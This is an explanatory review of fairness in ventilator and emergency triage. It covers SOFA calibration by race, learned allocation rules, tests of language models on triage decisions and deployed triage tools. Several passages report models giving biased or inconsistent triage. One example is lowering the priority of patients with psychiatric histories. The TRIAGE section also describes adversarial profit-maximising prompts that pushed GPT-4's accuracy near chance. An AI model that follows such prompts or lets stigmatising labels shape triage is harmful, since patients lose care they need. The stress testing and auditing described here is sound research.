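A score can be well calibrated for one group of patients and badly calibrated for another. Suppose a plan gives priority to patients whose predicted risk of death on a ventilator is below 35%. Every patient in two groups of 100 has a predicted risk of 40%, so none gets priority. In the first group 40 patients would die, as predicted, but in the second only 30 would. The second group's true risk is below the cutoff, so its patients should have been given priority.

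The mistake also leads to more deaths. If 100 ventilators go to a third group with a correctly predicted 33% risk of death, 67 patients survive, but 70 would have survived in the wrongly rejected group. Calculating the AUC separately for each group might not reveal the problem, because the AUC depends only on how patients are ranked by risk.

A plan that treats everyone with a SOFA score of 6 alike assumes that they have the same chance of survival, although SOFA itself doesn't produce a percentage. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, using 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black patients accounted for 16,688 of the stays and white patients for the rest. The median score was 4 in both groups. In Pennsylvania's first band, 2.7% of Black patients and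 3.8% of white patients died. After adjustment for differences between hospitals, Black patients' odds of death were 35% lower in that band and 22% lower in the last one.

Creatinine, the blood measurement used for SOFA's kidney points, may be part of the explanation. It is higher on average in Black patients than in white patients with equal kidney function. Consistent with this, Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same kidney points. But they were more likely to die than white patients with the same blood-clotting points, so fixing the kidney measure would not remove every difference.

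Miller and colleagues also estimated how often the plans would wrongly reject Black patients. They raised the cutoffs for Black patients by two SOFA points, the amount needed to equalize the odds of death between the Black and white patients who qualified for care. By this measure, if only the first band received care, the Pennsylvania plan would wrongly reject Black patients in 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of the total. New York's plan would do so in 9.0% and Maryland's in 6.5%.

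These estimates are probably too high, although the bias appears to be real. The 2,601 stays are those of Black patients with a score of 6 or 7, and the published counts imply that 9.4% of them ended in death. The figure for white patients was 11.1% at the same scores and 16.6% at a score of 8. The gap of 1.7 percentage points at scores of 6 and 7 therefore corresponds to about half a SOFA point, or perhaps a little more after adjustment for hospital. The two-point shift equalises the average risk of everyone who qualifies, including many patients with very low scores, but a fair cutoff depends on the risk of patients close to it.

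Other large studies report results in the same direction. Ashana and colleagues (2021) studied pre-pandemic patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure and, according to Riviello and colleagues, found that two common severity scores were less well calibrated for Black patients. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (2026) cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA and two other scores predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

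*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025) gives the clearest calibration figures. These are from the patients its authors used to check their model:

| Group | Deaths predicted by SOFA | Deaths predicted by SOFA and age | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.7% | 14.2% | 14.5% |
| Black | 13.6% | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| Hispanic | 13.2% | 11.9% | 8.9% |

SOFA predicted nearly the same mortality for all three groups, while actual mortality ranged from 8.9% to 14.5%. Adding age reduced the error somewhat for Hispanic patients but very little for Black patients. Ethicists also disagree about whether age should count in triage.

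### When the score is accurate and the result is still unequal

Recalibrating a score does not remove a gap in priority between groups if one group arrives sicker. In the Boston study, 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) were in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 others (8.1%). Riviello and colleagues found no sign that the score was less accurate for Black patients. The AUC was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for white patients, and calibration tests detected no significant error in either group, though 79 patients are too few to rule out an error. Black patients were more than twice as likely as white patients to have COVID-19, and the researchers attribute Black patients' lower priority to more severe illness.

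The difference in priority is uncertain, because its p-value was 0.046 and would have been about 0.10 if one of the 12 patients had scored slightly better. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (2021) covered 1,127 patients in two hospitals and found no significant link between race or ethnicity and priority. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* covered 2,320 patients in Connecticut and found that Black patients, but not Hispanic patients, were more likely than white patients to have a score of 6 or more. Miller and colleagues add that equal shares in each priority group don't establish fairness, because patients with the same priority may have different chances of survival.

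If Black patients get lower priority because a score overstates their risk, better prediction will help them and save more lives. But if the cause is that they are more ill, perhaps after years of worse living conditions and care, planners have to decide whether to compensate for that. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) is part of a revision of the Pennsylvania plan that raised the priority of patients from deprived neighbourhoods to compensate.

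Some ethicists would prefer a lottery. Riviello and colleagues compared a lottery with the Massachusetts score, using the 244 patients in their study who had been ventilated and assuming that anyone refused a ventilator would die. When 30 patients had to go without ventilators, the score led to 8 extra deaths and the lottery to 23. When 140 had to go without, the figures were 76 and 88, a difference that could be due to chance. The score seems to have worked well for identifying the few patients with the worst prospects but much less well for choosing among the rest. The lottery did not consistently help any racial group.

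### Rules that a program learns

Machine learning can be used to predict death from more data than SOFA uses, or to search for the allocation rule itself. With the first approach, people still have to decide what to do with the prediction. Grand-Clément and colleagues describe how Anderson and colleagues predicted both survival and time on the ventilator. Time matters because a ventilator that one patient needs for 20 days might instead serve four patients who need it for five days each.

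Grand-Clément and colleagues took the second approach. They modelled each patient as moving between states of health, with a decision when the patient first needs a ventilator and again after 48 and 120 hours. Each outcome carries a penalty. The penalty for death is about 100 times that for survival, and penalties rise by 10% with each further period on the ventilator. The program works backwards from the last decision to find the choices with the lowest expected penalty. The researchers also required the rule at each decision to be a small decision tree, so that staff could follow it and the public could debate it.

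The short rule it found denies a ventilator to patients with a SOFA score of 11 or more at the start and withdraws it from those with 10 or more at a later check. The team then simulated the spring of 2020 with only 180 ventilators, although the hospitals had used up to 253, and assumed that 99% of patients without one would die.

| Rule | Average deaths among 807 patients | Deaths above the actual 543 |
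|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York's plan | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Learned decision tree | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Learned rule with no limit on complexity | 568.5 | 25.5 |

New York's plan saved only two or three more lives than taking patients in order of arrival. At the first decision it did worse than chance, since more than 40% of the patients it would have turned away survived, compared with 33% of all patients. The learned tree led to about a fifth fewer extra deaths than New York's plan. Keeping the rule simple enough to read led to five or six more deaths, which seems acceptable for a rule that people can inspect and challenge.

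Adding other illnesses and demographic data to the program left the number of deaths about the same, and adding only age increased it. Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest two reasons. The more convincing one is that splitting 807 patients into more categories leaves too few in each to estimate what happens next. The other is that age may be a poor predictor of death from COVID-19, but survivors in their own data were significantly younger, and much larger studies found that age predicts death better than SOFA does.

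In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) used more data and a more complicated method, reinforcement learning, in which a program makes choices in a simulation, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its choices to increase that reward. Each day, the program chose which patients would get the available ventilators. It gained a point for each patient who left hospital alive and lost one for each who died or went without a ventilator. It also lost more points the further the racial makeup of the patients it ventilated departed from that of the patients who needed ventilation.

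The data covered 11,773 admissions to one health system, with 38 facts about each patient. Li and colleagues trained the program on admissions up to July 2021 and tested it on 5,271 later ones. The table shows results with 40 ventilators and a peak demand of 85. Survival is a percentage of the patients who would have survived with no shortage. Parity is the lowest ventilation rate among racial groups divided by the highest.

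| Rule | Survival | Parity | Black patients ventilated | White patients ventilated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 96.9% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| Decision tree | 76.2% | 94.4% | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 86.4% | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| SOFA bands | 80.9% | 92.4% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| SOFA, other illnesses and age | 82.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| Learned, no fairness penalty | 84.8% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
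| Learned, with fairness penalty | 85.4% | 95.2% | 80.0% | 82.8% |

Without the penalty, the program saved more lives than SOFA but shared ventilators less equally. Adding the penalty raised parity by eight points without reducing survival. When Li and colleagues increased the penalty further, survival eventually fell, and at extreme values the program gave little weight to saving lives compared with equal shares. They reported the setting just before survival began to drop. A hospital that wanted more equality than that would have to accept some additional deaths, and no algorithm can determine how many are acceptable.

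Li and colleagues' program beat the best conventional rule by 3.4 percentage points, or roughly 130 lives among the test patients if they died at the same rate as the whole group. That is a substantial gain, but the team had to train a separate model for each number of ventilators from 1 to 85, and staff could not explain to a family why the program had not chosen their relative for a ventilator. The decision tree in the table, a version of Grand-Clément and colleagues' method, barely beat the lottery. Grand-Clément and colleagues had warned that their rules need retraining for each new group of patients. The same may well be true of Li and colleagues' program, which nobody has tested in another health system.

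Allowing hospitals to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another affected survival more than the choice of algorithm did. The results in the table assume that hospitals may not do this. When Li and colleagues allowed daily reallocation, survival under the ordinary SOFA bands rose to 87.9%, higher than their own program achieved without reallocation. Ethicists generally regard withdrawing a ventilator in these circumstances as morally equivalent to not offering it, but Grand-Clément and colleagues note that withdrawing it may distress staff more.

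### Why records can't show what a rule would have done

Nobody in these studies was refused a ventilator, so the records include patients who survived but might have died if refused one. *Modeling Outcomes Using Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* applied New York's criteria to 205 ventilated COVID-19 patients. The criteria would have withheld or withdrawn the ventilator from 117 of them, 28 of whom survived. The records don't include patients who would have benefited from the freed ventilators, because no one was waiting for one.

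Researchers usually assume that everyone refused a ventilator dies. Riviello and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because their hospitals were using ventilators only after other breathing support had failed. But the assumption still affects the results. In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues' program led the best conventional rule by 2.1 percentage points (90.5% to 88.4%) when refusal always meant death. The lead shrank to 0.3 points (96.4% to 96.1%) when only one in ten refused patients died.

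Assuming that every patient without a ventilator dies also hides the difference between a patient's chance of survival and the benefit of treatment. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of surviving with a ventilator and 50% without, and another has 60% with and 5% without. Ranking patients by expected survival would give the ventilator to the first, who gains 40 percentage points, even though the second would gain 55. Under the assumption, the first appears to gain 90 points and the second 60, so no study that relies on it can detect the mistake.

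The records may also omit patients who declined intensive care or whose doctors thought it was hopeless, so a model trained on admitted patients may be wrong about the others. In a real shortage, the triage team might have to assess patients whom doctors would once have admitted routinely, and staff might be too stretched to give the care that produced the recorded survival rates.

Past treatment also affects the recorded outcomes. Suppose doctors routinely stop treatment when a patient's SOFA score reaches 15. All of these patients die, so a score of 15 looks hopeless in the records even if a fifth of them would have recovered with continued treatment. A program trained on those records would recommend the same practice and appear very accurate. Decisions to limit treatment could also distort comparisons by race. In Miller and colleagues' data, 9.7% of white patients had a limit on their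 treatment, such as a do-not-resuscitate order, compared with 5.6% of Black patients. This could by itself make white patients more likely to die at a given score. The racial difference remained when the researchers repeated the analysis on patients with no such limits.

### Eight plans on one set of patients

A randomised trial of ventilator rationing would be unethical in ordinary times and very hard to run in a crisis, so simulation is likely to remain the main way of comparing plans. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed framework so far. It extends *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (2023), which tested one plan, by testing eight: New York's, an improved version of New York's, Maryland's, Pennsylvania's, the University of California's, one from Saskatchewan, a lottery, and first come, first served.

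The framework uses 2,365 patients who were on ventilators in one New York City health system between March and June 2020. Rationing begins when patients need more than 250 ventilators, 95% of the number the system had before the pandemic. Actual demand peaked at nearly 350. For most plans, a simulated triage team meets at 10 each morning, ranks the patients due for assessment and allocates the ventilators. Patients not allocated a ventilator are assumed to die, although in some versions 10% or 30% of those who survived in reality still survive. The researchers ran each plan 10,000 times because many ties are broken at random.

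This improves on many earlier simulations, which modeled only one round of decisions. A single round doesn't capture how a patient who keeps a ventilator for three weeks affects everyone who arrives in the meantime. The framework also includes the plans' many special rules. The University of California's plan exempts critical care workers from triage for three days, and Saskatchewan's breaks ties by pregnancy, then healthcare work, then age.

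Walsh and colleagues could not program some of the triage rules. They had to leave out the University of California's criterion of metastatic cancer with an expected survival of a year or less, New York's catch-all exclusion for any other condition that is almost immediately fatal, and the mortality estimates that replaced SOFA in Pennsylvania's 2021 revision. Triage teams working through the night would probably apply such criteria inconsistently, since researchers with complete charts and plenty of time could not apply them. The simulation also has weaknesses. It counts missing SOFA measurements as normal, which makes some patients look healthier than they were, and it cannot distinguish patients who came off a ventilator because they recovered from those whose families chose comfort care.

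Walsh and colleagues have finished the simulations but have published only the method. They will report the results for survival, efficiency and equity separately, so the framework does not yet show which plan saves the most lives.

### The 2026 guidelines

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's 2026 guidelines contain little guidance because the panel wanted to base them on evidence instead of expert opinion. Nates and colleagues start from the aim of saving the most lives, but in their six statements they neither endorse nor reject SOFA or any other score, and they don't explain how to make triage fairer between groups. Most of the studies on triage tools measured how well a score predicts death, not how patients fare when a hospital uses one.

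The panel also declined to choose between doctors' judgment and order of arrival for deciding who gets a bed. It made no recommendation on moving patients to other hospitals, setting aside overflow areas outside intensive care, or who should staff those areas. Its one recommendation was early palliative care to shorten stays, based on evidence it rated as very low in certainty. Because the panel recommended neither for nor against triage scores, a hospital with a SOFA-based plan can keep it without contradicting the guidelines but can't cite them as support.

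## Tests of language models on triage decisions

A triage score uses a few measurements, but a language model can use everything a nurse has typed about a patient. Its output might be influenced by relevant information that a score would miss, or by details that have nothing to do with urgency. Researchers have tested for both effects, mostly using written cases and old patient records.

### Mass-casualty cases

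Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2024), in *TRIAGE*, tested six models on 87 patient descriptions from the training materials for START and JumpSTART, two methods for sorting the casualties of a disaster. The prompt tells the model that a bomb has exploded at a football stadium and that it must put each patient in one of four categories:

| Category | Patient's condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
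| Minor | Unlikely to get worse over days | Send elsewhere |
| Delayed | Serious, but probably stable for several hours | Treat after the Immediate patients |
| Immediate | Needs help within an hour to survive | Treat now |
| Expectant | Unlikely to survive with the care available | Comfort and pain relief only |

For example, a 19-year-old woman who is limp, has a slow pulse and takes more than 30 breaths a minute belongs in the Immediate category. Every model except Mistral-7B, a small open model, consistently did better than the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing.

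The team also tried adding instructions. Two were ethical, telling the model to follow moral duties or to maximise overall happiness. Two were adversarial, casting it as the assistant of a company bent on cutting costs or maximising profit. The coefficients of Kirch and colleagues' regression imply these chances of a correct answer on a typical case:

| Added instruction | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
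|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 75% |
| Follow moral duties | 64% | 71% |
| Maximise happiness | 59% | 58% |
| Cut costs | 83% | 62% |
| Maximise profit | 33% | 70% |

START already embodies an ethical choice, to save as many people as possible, and the answer key is whatever START prescribes. A model that reasons about duty or happiness may depart from the protocol, and every departure counts as a mistake. This may explain why moral reminders made the answers worse. Kirch and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of ethics, but it mostly measures how well a model applies a protocol.

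The profit instruction lowered GPT-4's score close to chance but barely affected Opus. The cost-cutting instruction lowered Opus's score but not GPT-4's. No hospital would use wording this crude (one prompt names a "Greedy Medical Corporation"), but a hospital might well tell a model to keep costs down. A model's score without such an instruction seems to predict poorly how it will respond to one.

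The GPT and Claude models mostly erred by putting patients in categories that use more resources. The two open models, Mistral and Mixtral, mostly erred the other way, which Kirch and colleagues consider more serious because it neglects someone in need. That is surely right for a single patient, but after a bombing, each patient wrongly marked Immediate occupies a team that somebody else needs. Scoring patients one at a time does not measure that harm.

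*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models on 50 vignettes. Half of the cases were emergencies, so sending every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models generally recognised the emergencies, but they more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. Newer models have since replaced all six.

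### One doctor's priorities

Most triage outside disasters leaves more to judgment than START, which supplies an answer for every patient. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) tested three models on a scenario in which a primary care doctor has one free slot tomorrow and two patients who want it. GPT-4o wrote short descriptions of 1,800 patients. Kohane, a physician, drew 200 pairs and chose whom to see first in each. The three models then chose between the patients in each pair, three times each, and later repeated the task with 100 of his other decisions as examples to follow.

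The table gives agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

| Model | With Kohane, before examples | With Kohane, after | Between its own runs, before | Between its own runs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

The models barely agreed with Kohane, and the examples reduced agreement for two of the three. No second doctor judged the pairs, so it is hard to know how bad that is. The 25 physicians in the VALUEPRISM study also agreed little with each other (kappa 0.24), though on a very different task. The disagreement between a model's own runs is more worrying, because even a doctor with unusual priorities would be expected to apply them consistently.

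Kohane proposes an index of how well a model responds to alignment, meaning an attempt to make its choices match a chosen standard. It adds the change in agreement with the doctor to the change in agreement between runs. For GPT-4o, that gives

(0.26 − 0.17) + (0.19 − (−0.14)) = 0.42

The index can be misleading. In another experiment, Kohane told the models to favour whichever patient stood to gain more quality-adjusted life years (years of life, weighted by how good they are). GPT-4o then gave identical answers in every run and had the highest index in the study, 1.07, even though its agreement with Kohane fell from 0.17 to 0.09. A hospital would do better to look at consistency and agreement separately.

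Agreement was much higher when one patient was plainly sicker. On 20 pairs drawn from groups with increasingly serious conditions, Claude matched Kohane every time. He then changed the standard so that anyone with eye pain went first, and Claude's kappa dropped to 0.31. When Kohane gave the models examples of the new ordering, Claude's kappa stayed at 0.31 and GPT-4o's fell from 0.25 to 0.17. Stating the new rule in a sentence might have worked better.

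When Kohane asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini which ethical principles they had used, all three cited favouring the worst-off, but they disagreed on who that was. Given a 43-year-old with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, GPT-4o and Claude chose the cancer patient, while Gemini chose the Alzheimer's patient for being older. A hospital that asked the models only for their principles would not have found this disagreement.

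Kohane warns against using his results to rank the models, and their developers have since released newer ones. The study also uses only one man's preferences, so it can't show whether a model would be easier to align with some doctors than with others.

### DARPA's In the Moment program

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (2022), has funded a much larger attempt to make software decide as people do. Its In the Moment program covers decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right, starting with military triage.

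Researchers on the program first tested whether instructions could change a model's priorities. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes 62 triage scenarios, each with options that express a high or low level of one of six attributes. These include fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, which means favouring patients who deserve it more, for example because they were hurt while helping others. Without instructions, Llama 2 13B picked the high option about half the time. It complied in 80% of cases when told to express a high level and in 76% when told to express a low level.

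A voting step raised these figures to 83% and 86%. The program collects five answers under the desired instruction and five under its opposite, then subtracts each patient's second count from the first. Suppose that under the desired instruction, "high fairness", three answers favour patient A and two favour B, while under "low fairness" four favour A and one favours B. A scores 3 − 4 = −1 and B scores 2 − 1 = +1, so the program chooses B. The subtraction removes any bias towards A that the model shows under both instructions. Voting didn't help overall with Falcon 7B, whose compliance rose from 39% to 49% for low levels but fell from 58% to 47% for high ones.

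These models were small and are now long out of date, and the scenario writers meant the right option to be obvious to a human reader. Following a description of fairness is also easier than imitating a particular medic. A later method, described in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the program's contractors, comes closer to imitating a medic. The language model only rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic then selects the option nearest the medic's own level. If a medic's level is 0.3 and the two options are rated 0.8 and 0.2, the method selects the second.

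The program has mostly judged success by whether people trust the result. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report on 64 military medical staff who made triage choices and then rated AI decision-makers that resembled them to varying degrees. Trust rose with resemblance, but the correlation was about 0.22, so resemblance accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to one of two AIs, they chose the one aligned with them over an unadjusted one 85% of the time. Because both options were AIs, this result doesn't show how many participants would have preferred to keep the decision themselves.

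*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a pilot with 263 civilians. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI made the same choice as the participant. The paper also concludes that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI, but its estimates don't support this. The relevant differences were not statistically significant, and removing the explanation appeared to lower trust more among people who disagreed with the AI.

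None of this shows that patients would do better. One of the four attributes in the military study is how much a person favours casualties from their own unit. Software aligned with a medic who favours their own unit will do the same, and the medic may trust it more because of it. Copying a trusted person makes sense where several choices are defensible, but someone still has to decide which of that person's habits the software should not copy.

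DARPA (2023) had planned to move on to mass-casualty events in the second phase. According to Kitware, that phase began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity, and aims to delegate decisions to AI with no human in the loop.

### Changing one detail about the patient

Researchers can test a model for bias without deciding which answer is right. In a counterfactual test, they hold the clinical facts fixed, change one other detail about the patient, and count the answers that change.

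The number of changed answers matters because the average can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model rates 300 of 1,000 patients as urgent, and adding a label changes 40 of them to non-urgent and 38 others to urgent. The share rated urgent falls only from 30% to 29.8%, yet 78 people get a different answer. That number should be compared with a baseline, since models sometimes change their answers when the text stays the same. If 50 answers change when the same text is run again, the label probably accounts for only about 28 of the 78.

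The most informative test of this kind also uses what later happened to the patients. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center published it in October 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they took emergency records from Stanford Medicine and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts, and paired patients who had seemed about equally ill at first but only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source models had to choose which patient should go first. When given neutral clinical information, all three chose the higher-risk patient much more often than chance would predict.

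The team then added details to the records, 18 kinds in all, and ran 221,556 comparisons. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports the size of the effects:

| Detail | Harmful effect on the model's choice |
|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | Up to 9.4% of choices moved away from the patient who later deteriorated |
| History of psychiatric emergencies | Up to 9.5% |
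| Stigmatizing wording in place of neutral wording | 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harm |

At worst, about 95 in every 1,000 such patients would lose their place because of a psychiatric history. These are the largest effects for any model and hospital, and typical effects are smaller. Labelling patients as frequent visitors did some harm with every model and at both hospitals.

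Some of the wording comparisons also change the facts about the patient. One contrasts a patient with opioid use disorder "on maintenance therapy" with one who injected heroin that day, which a triage nurse would want to know for clinical reasons. Another replaces "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months". Part of the 1.4 to 7.1 points may therefore reflect the models' use of clinical information, even if they used it badly.

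Lower priority for patients labeled as frequent visitors could similarly reflect stigma or a lower risk. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with the same vital signs, a well-calibrated forecaster would lower their priority a little. Researchers would have to compare the drop in priority with frequent visitors' actual risk to tell whether stigma plays a part. Even an accurate forecast would leave some frequent visitors to get worse in the waiting room, so a hospital may decide that triage should ignore past visits.

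### Race, income and housing

Other researchers have found that race does affect models' answers. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes *Disparity Laundering*, a study in which teams of language models discussed cases based on real emergency visits. Calling a patient "Black" made the team's decision more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and did not change it in the other three. This count does not show how much more urgent the decisions became.

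This is compatible with the UT Southwestern result. Jarrett and colleagues looked for labels that moved a deteriorating patient down the queue, so their measure would not count a label that moved the patient up as harmful, even though it could harm whoever dropped a place as a result.

The largest study of such labels found effects in the same direction. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, used 500 emergency vignettes, each in 24 versions, one without a label and the others with labels such as Black, unhoused, bisexual or high-income. Nine models answered four questions about each version, for a total of 432,000 answers.

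Triage priority changed the least of the four questions. Llama 3.1 70B gave Black and Native American patients urgency scores 2.7% higher than in the plain version, and Gemma 2 9B scored unhoused patients 3.0% higher. These three differences are weak evidence, because 23 labels and nine models make 207 such comparisons, and chance alone would make about ten of them significant at the usual 5% threshold. Pooling the models gives somewhat firmer evidence that five groups, including Black and unhoused patients, were more likely to count as urgent, but by less than two points on a 100-point scale.

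The labels affected other decisions much more than triage levels, so a hospital that checked only triage levels would miss most of the effect. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was labeled unhoused. The models as a group recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

Omar and colleagues count any difference between a model's answers to the plain version of a vignette and to the other versions as bias. This is reasonable when sexual orientation affects the treatment of a sprained wrist, but less so when housing affects hospital admission, since a homeless patient has no home to rest in. The vignettes are also fictional, so there are no outcomes to show which answer was better for the patient. *EQUITRIAGE (2026)*, an audit that swaps the gender of patients in real Boston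 records, leaves out pregnancy-related cases because the swapped versions would make no sense.

Removing race from a patient's record would not prevent bias if other details carry the same information. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such details, each in a positive and a negative version, and reported discriminatory shifts in triage. Another audit, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), used 352 children's emergency visits and repeated the test on 245 handbook cases, which helps show whether a pattern is specific to one hospital's records.

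These tests compare a model's decisions with its own decisions on altered records, but a hospital also needs to know how the model compares with the people now doing triage. UT Southwestern notes that staff, too, tend to give lower priority to patients they call "frequent flyers". A model that changed 5% of its decisions because of a label would be an improvement on a nurse who changed 10%, but making that comparison requires nurses to judge the same altered records. Conventional software isn't obviously safer than a language model. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found language models more robust than traditional machine learning to missing data and to changes in the kind of patient. They also examined bias by sex and race.

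### Two chatbots and the decision to leave intensive care

Hospitals also ration intensive care when they decide who can leave it, because each discharge frees a bed. In *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026) followed 398 adults in one intensive care unit from September 2024 to May 2025. They turned each patient's record into a standard prompt, asked ChatGPT and Gemini whether to discharge the patient, and compared the answers with the doctors' decisions.

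ChatGPT agreed with the doctors in 87.2% of cases and Gemini in 66.3%. The published rates imply that the doctors discharged 241 patients and kept 157, which gives these counts:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Would discharge a patient the doctors kept | 17 | 6 |
| Would keep a patient the doctors discharged | 34 | 128 |

ChatGPT agreed more closely with the doctors overall, but Gemini would have discharged fewer patients the doctors thought were not ready. The better choice depends on how full the unit is. An unnecessary extra day costs mostly money in a quiet week, but when the unit is full, 128 delayed discharges could leave other patients waiting for a bed, so a hospital might accept some of the risk of discharging people earlier.

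The doctors' decisions are also an imperfect standard. Some of the 17 patients whom only ChatGPT would have discharged might have done well on a ward, and some of those whom the doctors discharged may have had to come back. Doctors also know things that a standard prompt may omit, such as whether the ward has enough nurses that night. Comparing readmissions and deaths would be a better test, though it would not show how patients would have fared under the other decision.

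OpenAI and Google changed the models behind both chatbots during the nine-month study, so these figures may not describe any single version. The study is still closer to clinical work than most of the evidence, because its prompts came from the records of patients who were in the unit at the time.

Better predictions don't guarantee better care. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In four studies of adult emergency patients, AI models had a pooled AUC of 0.874 for critical illness or deterioration. The reviewers projected that such tools might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Those figures depend on assumed thresholds and on how common critical illness is, and they don't account for how busy nurses would respond to the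 extra alarms.

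## AI triage tools in working emergency departments

Emergency departments in the United States and China use software that suggests a triage level for each arriving patient. Most of these tools are conventional prediction models trained on past visits, and a nurse makes the final decision.

### From vital signs to a suggested level

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI triage tool that three emergency departments in one northeastern US health system introduced at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The nurse records the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, current medical problems and means of arrival. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then estimates three risks: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they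 will be admitted. Each department has a version trained on its own patients.

The program then converts the risks into a level on the five-point Emergency Severity Index. If the risk of critical illness or emergency surgery is above a set cutoff, it suggests level 1 or 2. For everyone else, it suggests level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. For example, if the cutoff for critical illness is 8%, a 70-year-old with low oxygen and a 12% risk gets a 2, while a 25-year-old with a sprained wrist and almost no chance of admission gets a 5. Within seconds, the nurse sees the suggested level and a short explanation of which details raised or lowered the risk, then either accepts the level or enters a different one.

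This changes what the lower levels mean. A nurse using the ordinary index separates levels 3 to 5 by how many tests and treatments a patient will probably need. Someone with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a scan, but will almost certainly go home, could be a 3 under the index and a 4 under the tool.

KATE, a tool at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, draws on nurses' notes and the patient's earlier records. It can warn a nurse that a patient with a fever has sickle cell disease, which makes the fever more dangerous, even if the patient doesn't mention it. A senior nursing director told TechTarget in *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* that triage accuracy had risen from about 55% to between 65% and 70%. These figures are the hospital's own estimate, and it was running other improvement projects at the same time. In Shanghai, nine emergency departments were piloting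 the same system as one another in mid-2025, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, a survey of the nurses who used it.

### Six months before and six months after

Taylor and colleagues (2025) evaluated the three-department tool in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*. They compared the 180 days before each department introduced it with the 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits. The counts that Levin and colleagues give from that study imply these changes:

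| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (most urgent) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4–5 (least urgent) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

The tool mainly moved people from the middle level, where waits tend to be longest, to the lowest two, whose patients often go to a fast-track area. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and Taylor's team attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, a notice for a webinar by researchers from the project, gives a 33% cut in the time to initial care and a 17.3% cut in the time to care for the critically ill. But the share of patients who left before staff had decided what to do with them barely changed, from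 2.3% to 2.2%.

Nurses also recognised more of the patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article on the study. This is the most encouraging result because the number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, so the nurses don't seem to have identified more critically ill patients just by rating more people as urgent.

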